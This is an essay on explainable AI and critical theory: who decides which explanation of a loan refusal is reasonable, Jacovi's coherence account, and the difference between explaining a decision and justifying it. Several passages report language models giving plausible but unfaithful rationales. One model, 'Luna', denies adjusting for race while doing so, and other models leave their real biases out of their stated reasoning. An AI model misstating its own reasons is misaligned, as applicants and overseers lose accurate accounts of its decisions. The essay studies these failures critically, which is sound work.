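# Power, context and reasonable AI explanations: the critical-theory critique

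## AI explanations and critical theory: the background

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops tools to explain what AI systems do. It grew because banks, employers and schools came to rely on models that nobody can understand just by inspecting them, and because people want to know why a model's decision went against them. Any decision has many true explanations. Somebody chooses which to give, and somebody sets the standard it must meet. Critics who draw on critical theory, a tradition of social thought that diagnoses domination in order to reduce it, argue that power shapes both choices.

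### One refusal, four explanations

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on German loan applications from the 1970s to predict which applicants were bad credit risks. It gave one applicant a 70% likelihood of being a bad risk, above the 25% cut-off, so the loan was refused. The applicant had between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks in a current account and wanted 48 months to repay, compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants.

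A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input influenced the output. Here, the 48-month term raised the estimated risk most, followed by the low balance, while the applicant's credit history lowered it. The most widely used method, SHAP, measures how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to a set of other features, and averages that change over all possible sets.

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original, and the explanation is a rule taken from the surrogate. An invented example is that the bank refuses loans of over three years to people with less than 200 marks in their account. *ReasonX* (2026) uses a decision tree as the surrogate. It can also compare the applicant's rule with a neighbouring rule that leads to approval, while holding fixed what the applicant cannot change, such as age.

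A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for a term of 20 months. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the usual formal version. For a refused application x and a classifier H, the method searches a set of feasible changes for the change a that makes H(x + a) an acceptance at the lowest cost C(x, x + a). Whoever writes the cost function C therefore decides which changes to an applicant's life count as small.

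A written rationale turns such results into prose, and a large language model now often writes it. In the German case, the rationale described the requested term as "dramatically longer" than the average among approved applicants, although nothing in the attribution scores corresponds to "dramatically".

All four explanations could be accurate about the same refusal, but they would prompt different responses from the applicant. An applicant given a rule might dispute the bank's policy, whereas one given a counterfactual might reapply for a shorter loan.

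The explainer is the party that gives an explanation, and the explainee is the person who receives it. A decision subject is a person about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision. An applicant who is refused credit is the decision subject and often the explainee too, but the explainee can also be someone else. In the credit example in *ReasonX*, the main purpose is to help the decision maker understand the decision, as well as to show the applicant what to do next. What an explanation should contain depends on who the explainee is. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that informs a refused applicant that a credit score of 580 "contributed -0.35 to the decision", a number that an analyst could use but most applicants could not.

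An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process that produced the output. Its plausibility is how convincing it seems to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are a practical worry in lending because applicants can rarely check them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluent prose makes an ungrounded credit rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

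Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for such errors and whom they affect. They had five language models write explanations for 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, on credit, employment and education. Certain feature values led the language models to make plausible but false statements. Because those values were more common in some social groups, those groups received less faithful explanations. When the researchers disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or race, the language models also explained less to groups with a history of discrimination or a stereotype of poor outcomes, or described their cases more negatively. A more faithful language model removed the disparity in faithfulness. It did not remove the differences in detail and tone, which is unsurprising because an accurate explanation can still be less detailed or more negative than another applicant's.

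### Explaining a decision and justifying it

None of the four explanations includes a reason for the 25% cut-off. In the study, the researchers chose it so that enough applicants would fail for the statistics to work. A bank would have its own reasons, probably to do with the losses it will bear. An applicant who asks why the cut-off is there, and whether it should be, is not asking how the model reached 70%.

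Philosophers call this the difference between explanation and justification. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), a work on the logic of agency and obligation, summarises the usage in ethics, where an explanation gives reasons why something happened as it did and a justification gives reasons why it is good that it happened.

The relationship between explanation and justification is less settled. According to a survey that *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cites as typical of AI research, a justification may, but need not, explain how the decision was made. On this view, a bank could justify refusing a loan by pointing to the harm that unpayable debt does to borrowers, without explaining its model. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri in treating explanation as one part of justification,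 which must also show why the decision is right and just. The bank would then have to explain how it reached the decision, even if its purpose was worthy.

Some computer scientists use "justification" in a narrower sense. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition on which a justification gives reasons to believe that the prediction is correct. A bank could fully justify a prediction in this sense without settling whether its refusal was fair. An applicant may really have a 70% chance of defaulting and still have good grounds to object to the terms on which the bank lends.

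People can easily mistake an explanation of a decision for a justification of it, and a bank may benefit when an applicant does. "Your repayment period was too long" explains a refusal, but the applicant may also take it as proof that the refusal was right. *Explaining Explanations in AI* raises the possibility that a decision maker could exploit this deliberately, by offering a seemingly rational basis for an unjustifiable decision to nudge the recipient not to contest it. The paper also notes that people explain things to each other through conversation that resembles argument. It connects this to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who based a theory of justification on discussion among those affected. Habermas belongs to critical theory, the tradition from which the critics take their name.

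### Critical theory, narrow and broad

In the narrow sense, critical theory is the work of the Frankfurt School, several generations of philosophers and social theorists in the Western European Marxist tradition who gathered from the 1930s around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) takes a 1937 essay by Max Horkheimer, the Institute's director, as the usual reference point. Horkheimer contrasted critical theory with traditional theory, which models itself on the natural sciences, describes the facts and treats the existing social order as given. He accepted empirical research but argued that researchers who never examine where their categories come from reinforce the arrangements that produced them. For example, a critical theorist studying lending would ask which traits predict default, as a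 traditional researcher would, but also how "creditworthiness" came to mean what it does and who benefits from that meaning. The aim of critical theory is emancipation, which for Horkheimer meant removing all forms of domination.

The Frankfurt School's characteristic method is immanent critique, in which the critic looks for norms that a practice contains, often unstated, and uses them to press for its transformation. This differs from external critique, which judges a practice by standards its participants do not accept, and from internal critique, which holds them to standards they already profess. For example, a bank that gives refused applicants a reason treats them as people who are owed one and so, arguably, as people entitled to answer back. A critic can start from that norm and ask why the refusal letter provides no means of reply.

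Ideology critique is the standard example of the method. It targets beliefs and habits that make domination look natural or unavoidable. The critic faults them for being distorted, for helping to sustain domination and for having grown out of it. This matters for AI explanations because even a true statement can make domination look natural or unavoidable. For example, a bank's refusal letter that mentions only the applicant's bank balance presents the refusal as a fact about the applicant and leaves out the bank's own choices.

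Habermas, the leading figure of the second generation, wanted a firmer basis for such criticism and looked for it in communication. He held that people who argue in earnest already presuppose certain conditions, including that the better argument should prevail and that nobody is coerced. From this he concluded that a norm of action is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Habermas knew that real discussions fall short of these conditions, but the conditions can be used to show where interests and power have distorted a discussion.

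In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno described reason itself as an instrument of domination. Habermas replied that anyone who explains how all rational standards became corrupt must leave "at least one rational criterion intact", or the explanation has no basis. Anyone who says that power settles which AI explanations pass as reasonable faces the same difficulty, because they need some sense of "reasonable" that power has not settled. Later theorists, including Amy Allen, answer that Habermas underestimated how far power reaches into communication. His followers accept that power distorts communication but maintain that only public reasoning can detect the distortions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this dispute as unresolved.

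In the broad sense, critical theory is any theory that reflects on and serves the emancipatory aims of a social movement, including feminist, critical race, queer and decolonial theory. Much of the work on AI is critical theory of this kind. *Decolonial AI* (2020) objects that early codes of AI ethics, such as the Asilomar principles of 2017, did not address whose values they represented. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) draws on Black feminism and care ethics, traditions that begin from concrete problems and distrust universal principles that take a privileged Western white man as the standard person.

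Writers on AI usually add the French philosopher Michel Foucault, although the encyclopedia files him under a third sense of the term, with post-structuralism. They take from him the idea that power forms people as well as constraining them. *The Power of Computer Vision*, by the philosopher Rosalie Waelen (2023), applies this idea to cameras that analyse faces and behaviour, which can alter how people act and see themselves. Similarly, an applicant might learn from a refusal letter to arrange their life around whatever raises their score.

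### Waelen's argument about AI ethics

Waelen argues that AI ethics is best understood as a critical theory, which on her account analyses power in order to further emancipation and tries to change society as well as describe it. She restates nearly all of the eleven principles that recur in published AI ethics guidelines in terms of power, of which she distinguishes four kinds. Privacy becomes the capacity to control what happens to one's information. Trust becomes the expectation that those who hold power over a person will not misuse it. Justice concerns which relations of power are acceptable. Waelen finds one concern behind all of these, that AI should not stand in the way of people's autonomy, and she concludes that the field has always had an emancipatory aim without stating it. She concedes that environmental sustainability fits badly, since it can serve ecosystems as well as people.

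In this scheme, explainability falls under transparency, which Waelen restates as empowerment, because people who understand the basis of a decision can better control how it affects them. This captures why people ask for explanations but leaves out cases where the explanation is itself a way of influencing the person who receives it, as when a reassuring letter dissuades someone from complaining.

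The objection to Waelen's argument is that restating a principle shows what the field could be about, but not what its members do. As evidence, Birhane and colleagues annotated 526 papers from the two leading AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 to 2021, and asked how far each dealt with the unequal impact of AI systems on different groups. Forty per cent did not mention any impact on people, and another 31% mentioned unequal impact only weakly. These results would be unlikely in a field whose working aim was emancipation. The *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto* (2025) calls on AI ethics to form an alliance with critical theories, which would be an odd request if AI ethics were already a critical theory. Asaro (2023), in *Politicizing Data*, sees a deeper mismatch, and argues that a framework of individual ethical responsibility is poorly suited to examining power.

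The survey figures call for caution. They stop in 2021, by which time the share of papers that did not address impact had fallen from 61% to 29%, and unequal impact is a rough proxy for power. Even so, the objection defeats the claim that AI ethics is a critical theory in practice. Waelen can still make the weaker claim that analysing AI in terms of power is fruitful, whatever the field has done so far, and the objection does less to undermine that. She admits, however, that such an analysis is harder to turn into legislation than a list of principles.

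### Who settles which explanation is good enough

An analysis of power in AI explanations starts with the people who set the standard. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether AI models can replace human participants in studies that compare explanation methods. In one experiment, models played rejected loan applicants and rated recourse plans, which are steps a person can take to get a better decision from the same system. GPT-5 rated 200 plans, and the team compared its answers with those of people in an earlier study, who had said how willing they were to act on the plans.

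The team measures how good a recommendation is by multiplying whether each applicant follows the advice by the resulting benefit, then averaging over applicants. The benefit can include both the loan money the applicant receives and the interest the bank earns. A plan that mainly profits the bank could therefore score well if applicants follow it, and applicants had no part in choosing this measure. The three researchers did the work at JP Morgan and present the method as a complement to studies with real users.

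European Union law entitles people to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of certain AI-assisted decisions, and somebody has to judge whether an explanation meets that standard. When a bank refuses a loan, that might be the bank, a regulator, a researcher with a formula or the person who was refused. The critics start from an account of successful explanation by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, which leaves open the social question of who decides which explanation is good enough.

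## What makes an explanation succeed: Jacovi's account and its open question

Alon Jacovi and several co-authors developed the account while he was a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. An early paper showed that a faithful explanation can still mislead people, because they read more into it than it contains. A later paper proposed a general standard of success, based on what the person receiving the explanation comes to understand.

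### How people explain behaviour

Both papers build on the work of Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

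According to the survey, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which philosophers call the foil. They rarely expect a complete list of causes. Explainers select one or two from a number that may be infinite, influenced by cognitive biases, and adapt the explanation to what they think the other person already believes. Miller attributes the selection to habits of thought, and the critics add that explainers' interests also affect it.

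Part of the survey concerns social attribution, which is how people explain the behaviour of others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, contrast it with causal attribution, which assigns a chain of causes to behaviour. Social attribution assigns an intention to whoever or whatever produced the behaviour, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People do this even with things that have no mind. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants saw emotions and intentions in simple moving shapes. Similarly, if a translation system keeps giving "doctor" a masculine form, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs.

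Philosophers disagree about whether explanation tools ever reveal a model's reasons. Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that they do not. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument does not depend on who is right, because it concerns what users will infer.

### Faithful explanations that mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg studied highlights, which are words in a text that a system marks as important to its decision. Some systems produce highlights in two steps. For an input text x, a component called the selector, m_s, produces a mask h, a string of ones and zeros that keeps some words and hides the rest. A second component, the predictor, m_p, makes the decision from the remaining words. The whole system is therefore

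m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x),

where ⊙ means applying the mask to the text. Researchers had accepted these highlights as faithful because the predictor cannot have used words it never received.

The weakness is that the selector may already have made the decision. Suppose it highlights words near the beginning of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. The predictor could then classify a review by the highlight's position and ignore the words, while a user would assume the words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, one that carries information in a form its audience would not expect. It still passes the usual test of faithfulness because the predictor received only the highlighted text.

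To test whether this could happen in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict the decision from the mask alone, without the words. They tried it on highlights from three existing methods: one by Lei and colleagues, one by Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor separately.

| Texts | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
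|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.11 | no result | 54.23 |
| AG News (news stories, four topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.33 | 33.45 | no result | 38.88 |

In most cases the mask revealed something about the decision, though the masks from Lei and colleagues' method revealed almost nothing on the medical texts. In a second test, the classifier received only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. It predicted the decisions better from these than from the same counts for the full text.

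Neither test shows that the predictors used these signals, and Jacovi and Goldberg say only that there is "no guarantee" that they did not. A pattern in the mask could also come from how the reviews are written. If enthusiastic reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last sentence, a selector that picks out verdicts will highlight the ends of positive reviews. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that the two-step design guarantees an explanation people will read correctly, but it does not show that any of the three methods misled anyone.

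Another failure matters more to someone who wants to dispute a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. A system wrongly classes the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing the word with "Hawaii" would reverse the decision. People avoid giving reasons like that, so a selector trained to imitate human highlights learns to select "disappointed" instead. The user sees an understandable mistake but not the prejudice behind it. This can happen without anyone intending it, unlike the misleading explanations a company might design.

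Jacovi and Goldberg argue against requiring explanations to be plausible, because the explainer may want to persuade while the explainee wants to understand how the system reached its decision. An explanation optimised to persuade is most harmful when the decision is wrong. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is "an ethical issue". Their position is close to the critics' concern, since they recognise that the two parties can want different things from the same explanation.

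Jacovi and Goldberg propose aligned faithfulness. An explanation has this property if it accurately describes the causes of a decision and the system behaves as people will assume from the explanation. People may take a highlight for a summary that the system made before deciding, or for evidence that it picked out afterwards. The two-step design guarantees neither interpretation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reverse the order. The predictor decides from the full text, the selector then picks out some words, and a final check confirms that those words alone lead to the same decision. Users can then safely read the highlight as evidence for the decision.

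An explanation can still leave out some of the evidence. In the Iran example, "disappointed" might pass the final check without the user learning about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this with a procedure in which the user names a different decision and marks the words that seem to support it. The system then finds the smallest addition to those words that restores the original decision. If a user marked everything except "Iran" as grounds for a positive decision, the system would probably return "Iran". They also describe an automatic version that could find the same word. With either version, the user learns about the prejudice only if someone makes the procedure available.

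### Success as coherence

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) extend the argument from highlights to AI explanations in general. They judge an explanation by the explainee's mental model, or understanding of how the behaviour came about. An explanation succeeds if the mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system do not contradict it. In their everyday example, someone who thinks that a ball under a cup still exists will find nothing to contradict this when they lift the cup.

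In the German loan case, an applicant might conclude that the bank refused the loan because of the 48-month term and would accept 20 months. If the bank then refused an otherwise identical application for 20 months, the applicant's mental model would be incoherent. Jacovi and colleagues do not count this as a final failure, since the applicant can revise the mental model, ask again and test the new version. They regard the whole exchange as the explanation.

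Faithfulness helps make an explanation coherent, but Jacovi and colleagues' account does not require it. They argue that explanations of complex models probably can't be both completely faithful and readable, and that people accept each other's explanations without proof that they are correct. On their account, an explanation succeeds if a sufficient search turns up no contradiction. They call the amount of searching the budget.

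### The four parts of an explanatory narrative

Jacovi and colleagues draw on research into how people understand human action, particularly that of the psychologist Bertram Malle, to work out what an explanation must contain. They illustrate their answer with an accident involving a self-driving car. Debris on the camera caused the software to misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. At that speed the car hit a bump it could not detect, left the road and crashed into a wall.

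A complete account of the accident has four parts. The internal representation is how the system represents the world, which here includes a 50 km/h limit and a rule to stay within it. The representation causes are what produced this representation, namely the sign, the camera and the debris. The external cause is the bump, which affected the outcome without affecting what the software represented. The contrast case shows what difference a cause made. It can be imaginary, such as the same journey with a clean camera, or real, such as a journey the previous week when the camera was clean and the car passed safely at 20 km/h.

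Jacovi and colleagues include the internal representation because people will assume a machine has one anyway. They do not claim that machines have minds. In research they cite, even students of AI attributed human-like thinking to a system based on its explanations, and did so more when the explanations were in ordinary language.

When an explanation lacks a part, the person receiving it fills it in, often wrongly. A system might explain that it classed a photographed cat as a carnivore because it detected whiskers. This explanation supplies a representation but not its cause. Most people would assume that the cat's whiskers caused the detection, but the system might have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. They would discover the error only when the system reported whiskers in a photograph with grass but no whiskers.

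Feature attributions have the opposite gap, because they identify a cause but not how the system represents it. If an attribution marks "Mexican" in the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", the reader cannot tell whether the system treats the word as a nationality or as a type of food. Likewise, the refused applicant learns that the 48-month term raised the estimated risk, but not what term would have been short enough or what the model treats a long term as a sign of. One applicant might reapply with a 36-month term, and another might conclude that the bank does not lend to people on low incomes.

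All the common methods that Jacovi and colleagues examined lacked at least one of the four parts. They based this finding on what an imagined explainee might infer and did not test it on real people. Jacovi's user study with Hendrik Schuff and others, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), offers some empirical support for the general concern. When a display marked the important words in a text, the marking of neighbouring words changed how important people thought a word was. People can therefore misread an attribution even when every score in it is accurate.

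### When a language model states its own reasons

A language model can make a decision and then write an explanation of it. Jacovi and colleagues' analysis implies that such explanations will often supply a representation in words but omit what produced it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), citing earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, warns that a written rationale can make a biased hiring decision look reasonable without revealing its true cause.

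*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for such omissions in loan approvals by searching for features of an application that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared in its reasoning. It compared two older open models built on the same base, one trained on example answers and the other trained by reinforcement learning to reason towards answers that a program could check. Each had three unmentioned biases. The reasoning model favoured women, while the other favoured applications in a formal style. Biases appeared in the two models' reasoning at nearly the same rate, so training in reasoning had not made the stated reasons noticeably more faithful.

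*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared models' statements about race with their behavior. When asked to justify its trust in a report from a Black male professor, one model, Luna, answered that it "does not adjust reliability" for race, gender or profession. On average, however, it gave Black reporters slightly higher trust ratings, by an estimated 0.010 to 0.092, depending on the assumptions about sessions in which it declined to answer. Luna's statement may have been accurate for the professor, whom it gave a neutral 0.5, but it was wrong about how Luna generally treats race. A user who relied on it would have an incoherent mental model.

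Two of these hidden preferences favoured groups that critics usually expect a biased system to harm. So when a model's explanation omits a factor, the omission alone is not a sign that the explanation protects the powerful. But people cannot discover the factor from the explanation, whoever benefits.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that finds language models' counterfactual explanations of their own decisions unreliable and a 2026 paper that argues that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. Both could be right, because a stated reason might allow people to predict most of a model's decisions while omitting a factor that changes only a few. Such an explanation would do well on average by the standard of coherence, but the few decisions it fails to predict might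 all involve the same kind of applicant.

### How much testing is enough

Whether anyone finds those exceptions depends on the budget for checks. Suppose an explanation gives people a mental model that is wrong for 1% of applicants, all from a group that makes up 2% of applicants. A hundred checks on randomly chosen applicants would miss the problem about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). But the model is wrong for half of that group, so a tester who sampled from the group directly would find a contradiction almost immediately. The choice of which cases to check can therefore matter more than the number of checks.

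Applicants are in a worse position than any tester, because most of them see only their own decision. They have nothing to compare it with, so they can rule out almost no theory of why the bank refused them. The bank has thousands of decisions and can rerun the model whenever it likes. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting explainees question the system interactively, which would reduce this inequality, but only if the bank allows it.

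Simulatability, a common test of an explanation, measures how well the explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. Jacovi and colleagues treat it as a limited test of coherence, because it can detect contradictions only in the final decision. Replacing people with language models can make testing cheaper. In *ConSim* (2025), Jacovi, Antonin Poché and others gave the explanations to language models and asked them to make the predictions. *ConSim* reports that different language models ranked explanation methods consistently.

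*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores can mislead. The test cases were balanced so that the model under study was right in half of them. On several datasets, a language model given only the task description and the names of the categories predicted over 70% of the outputs. Always giving the right answer would have matched only 50% of them, so the language model must have made many of the same mistakes as the other model without being given any explanation. In one comparison, an explanation that presented words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as signs of a dentist scored the same on average as one that presented words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as signs that someone was not a dentist.

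When the category names were hidden, the highest scores went to a dummy explanation that revealed which name belonged to which category but contained nothing about how the model worked. Explanations helped more on a difficult task involving similar emotions, and Poché and colleagues do not conclude that language models ignore explanations altogether. They recommend testing more of the model's errors and including a dummy explanation for comparison. Without such precautions, a company could run thousands of cheap tests and learn little about whether its explanations help anyone.

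Jacovi and colleagues do not say how large the budget should be or who should decide. In a footnote, they call the question of size "societal or regulatory in nature" and beyond their scope. In their conclusion, they propose it as a topic for research and note that the answer will depend on the use.

### Where the critics come in

In another footnote, Jacovi and colleagues set aside the social uses of explanation, such as teaching and assigning blame, to concentrate on its cognitive function. They hold that the social uses build on this function, so they start with it. They also observe that research on explainees has mostly classified them by expertise, and they ask for work on other characteristics, including social ones. Their suggestions for future research include discourse theory, which studies how social conditions shape what people say and how others understand it.

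Critics can build on these remarks, but the remarks are not critical theory. Jacovi and colleagues do not discuss domination or ask who benefits when an explanation succeeds. Jacovi's other publications do not appear to do so either. Neither the dblp bibliography *Alon Jacovi* (to July 2024) nor the ACL Anthology author page *Alon Jacovi* (to 2025) lists a paper whose title or abstract applies critical theory.

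*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg, is the paper that comes closest to a conflict of interests. It draws on the sociology of trust and defines trust in an AI system as the belief that the system will keep to a particular "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating by race. In one of its examples, credit scoring, the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate. These risks call for different contracts, and a system could keep one while breaking the other. Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit, and they suggest the European Commission's guidelines as a source of useful ones. Their definitions do not settle whose contract takes priority when the officer and the applicant disagree.

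Other writers add the analysis of power. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) cite Jacovi and colleagues on the danger that people with an incomplete mental model of a system will think they understand it. They argue that institutions often give people enough information to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it, and that without critical reflection, explainability becomes "a tool of legitimation, not justice". They base this on earlier work by Virginia Eubanks, not on a test of their own. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) locates the problem in user testing. It argues that designers who look for the explanation that draws the least negative feedback will tend to choose one that prompts few objections.

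### An accurate understanding of an unjust rule

The critics' case applies even when an explanation is true and complete. Suppose a bank's model refuses any applicant who has moved house twice in three years. The bank tells a refused applicant that the two moves caused the refusal, that the model treats frequent moves as a sign of unreliability, that nothing outside the model affected the result, and that someone with one move would have been accepted. The applicant compares results with dozens of neighbours and finds no exceptions. The explanation is faithful, has all four parts and produces a coherent mental model.

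Suppose a bank counts moves against loan applicants, and one applicant has moved twice because landlords in the area routinely end the leases of poorer tenants. An explanation tells the applicant exactly how the rule works. The applicant concludes that people who move a lot do not get loans and never asks why the bank counts moves at all, but the explanation has still succeeded by Jacovi and colleagues' standard.

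They can reasonably reply that they set out to explain an AI system's behaviour, not to justify it. A coherent understanding of the decision also helps anyone who wants to challenge the bank, including the critics, because people cannot organise against a rule they do not know exists. An applicant who wrongly blamed a low bank balance would be even less able to object.

Still, the example shows why success in this sense does not determine whether an explanation is reasonable in most of the rival senses of that word. Checking for coherence reveals conflicts between what people believe about the system and what it does, but here there are none because the applicant's beliefs are true. The standard even slightly favors rigid rules, because a bank that considered why each applicant had moved would make more exceptions, and its decisions would be harder to predict.

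The account could accommodate the missing question. In an appendix, Jacovi and colleagues point out that the thing to be explained can be the model itself, contrasted with a different model. An applicant could then ask why the bank uses a model that counts moves instead of one that does not. To answer, the bank would have to mention its data and its choices. But the account does not oblige the bank to offer this contrast unprompted, and people who take the rule for granted are unlikely to ask for it.

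Whether the bank should volunteer it depends on what explanations are for. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that nobody can say what counts as an adequate explanation without knowing why explanations matter and who is owed them. If applicants are entitled only to understand how the bank's model behaves, this bank has done enough. The critics believe applicants are also entitled to the information they would need to object to the rule.

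## What "reasonable" can mean, and what the law accepts

Even if the bank that counts house moves gives a refused applicant a true and complete explanation, two people may disagree about whether it is reasonable, often because they mean different things by the word. "Reasonable" can mean that the explanation fits what its audience expects to hear, that the audience can understand it, or that it serves the recipient's purpose, such as getting a loan next time or deciding whether to complain. It can also mean that the explanation gives reasons the people affected could accept, which is what political philosophers ask of a public justification. A lawyer may mean only that the explanation is legally sufficient.

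An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another, as five possible replies to a refused applicant show. The replies about John and about the applicant's sex adapt examples from Kasirzadeh's *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021).

| The bank's reply | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income is too low", when the model gave income almost no weight | Expectations: people assume that banks look at income | Purpose: earning more would not help |
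| "With John's age and salary, you would have been approved" | Intelligibility: anyone can follow it | Purpose: nobody can change their age, and the comparison may hide the main factors |
| "The model counted your sex against you" | Purpose: the applicant now has grounds to sue | Acceptance: the applicant has good reason to reject the bank's reason |
| A 90-page lending policy that borrowers' groups helped to write | Acceptance: its reasons are ones borrowers could agree to | Intelligibility: few applicants could follow it |
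| "Length of residence" | Law: it can be enough in the United States | Purpose: the applicant cannot tell how long would be long enough |

The reply about sex shows how easily people confuse these tests. In Kasirzadeh's version, a hiring algorithm rejects a candidate called Nora, and the explanation is that she is female. Kasirzadeh holds that this is not a good explanation, even though it is true and Nora can understand it, because the system should never have used her gender. That is a fair criticism of the decision, but the explanation is an excellent account of it and would help Nora's lawyer. If evaluators marked it down, they would reward the company for giving a vaguer reason. An honest explanation of an unjust decision has to fail the test of acceptance, so that test is better suited to judging decisions than explanations of them.

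### How context changes the question

Many philosophers have tried to define explanation without mentioning an audience. Michael Strevens, for example, compares the conventions of communication to the atmospheric distortion that astronomers study only to see the stars more clearly.

Bas van Fraassen took the opposite view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that a why-question has three parts, all supplied by context. These are a topic (the fact to be explained), a contrast class (the alternatives to it), and a relevance relation (which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer). An answer has the form "this, in contrast to the alternatives, because A", where A is true and relevant in the required way. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not someone else, or why he ate the apple and not something else. Similarly, an applicant who asks why the bank refused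 the loan may want to know why a neighbour got one, or why the bank did not offer the loan at a higher interest rate, and a perfect answer to one of these questions could be useless as an answer to the other.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation. Without limits, any truth can explain any other in some context, and a believer in astrology can explain a death by the position of the planets. Similarly, if a bank treats only facts about the applicant as relevant, its letters will always count as answers by its own test, but it will never answer a question about its lending policy. Even when context makes clear what someone is asking, it doesn't establish that the limits on the question are fair.

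Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, also emphasize context but add that an answer to "why?" has to communicate what the fact depended on, usually its causes. In their main example, Alice comes back from Rome and her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome!" is a good answer if Bob can infer that she spent time in the sun. It is a worse answer if he knows that it rained all week, and it may be a poor one if he already knew about the trip.

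They turn this into a formal model. Let A mean that Alice was in Rome, B that it was sunny there, and C that something else tanned her, such as a salon. She has a tan if (A and B) or C. Bob knows this and can see the tan, which leaves five of the eight combinations of A, B and C possible. When he hears an answer m, his belief in each possible situation s changes according to

P(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) × 1[m is true in s],

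where the last term is 1 if the answer is true in that situation and 0 if it is false. "Because I was in Rome" is true only where being in Rome contributed to the tan. Two situations remain, and it was sunny in both, so Bob has learned about the weather although Alice never mentioned it. A speaker who anticipates such inferences can choose a short answer that conveys a lot.

The model helps explain why one refusal letter cannot suit everyone. "Your requested term was 48 months" may be enough for a mortgage broker, who knows roughly what terms banks prefer. A first-time borrower may not realise that a long term counts against an applicant. The bank sends the same kind of letter to both and has to guess what each already knows. Such models also usually assume that the speaker wants to inform the listener. A bank that mainly wanted to avoid complaints could anticipate its customers' inferences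 just as carefully and choose a different message.

### Whose values, and which kind of puzzle

Kasirzadeh argues that knowing what a particular listener needs is not enough, because people also judge explanations by ethical and social values. Nora's rejection can be explained in at least six ways. Three use her data to show which features correlated with the result, which caused it or would have changed it, and how she compares with similar candidates. The others describe the system's design, including its mathematics and what it optimises, the features chosen to represent a candidate, and the examples it learned from. Most explanation tools provide only explanations based on a person's data.

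Many value judgments become visible in the design explanations. Kasirzadeh cites a study of systems that allocated health care to the patients who would benefit most. The systems used predicted costs to measure benefit, which harmed Black patients. A list of the features that lowered one patient's score would not have exposed the problem, because the score itself measured the wrong thing. Kasirzadeh therefore wants ethicists, social scientists and other critics to assess explanations alongside engineers and the people affected.

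This proposal gives more help with adding explanations than with choosing between them. A letter with all six kinds would overwhelm most applicants. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every case needs all six and would ask for more kinds where the stakes are higher, but groups with different values could still disagree about which to leave out.

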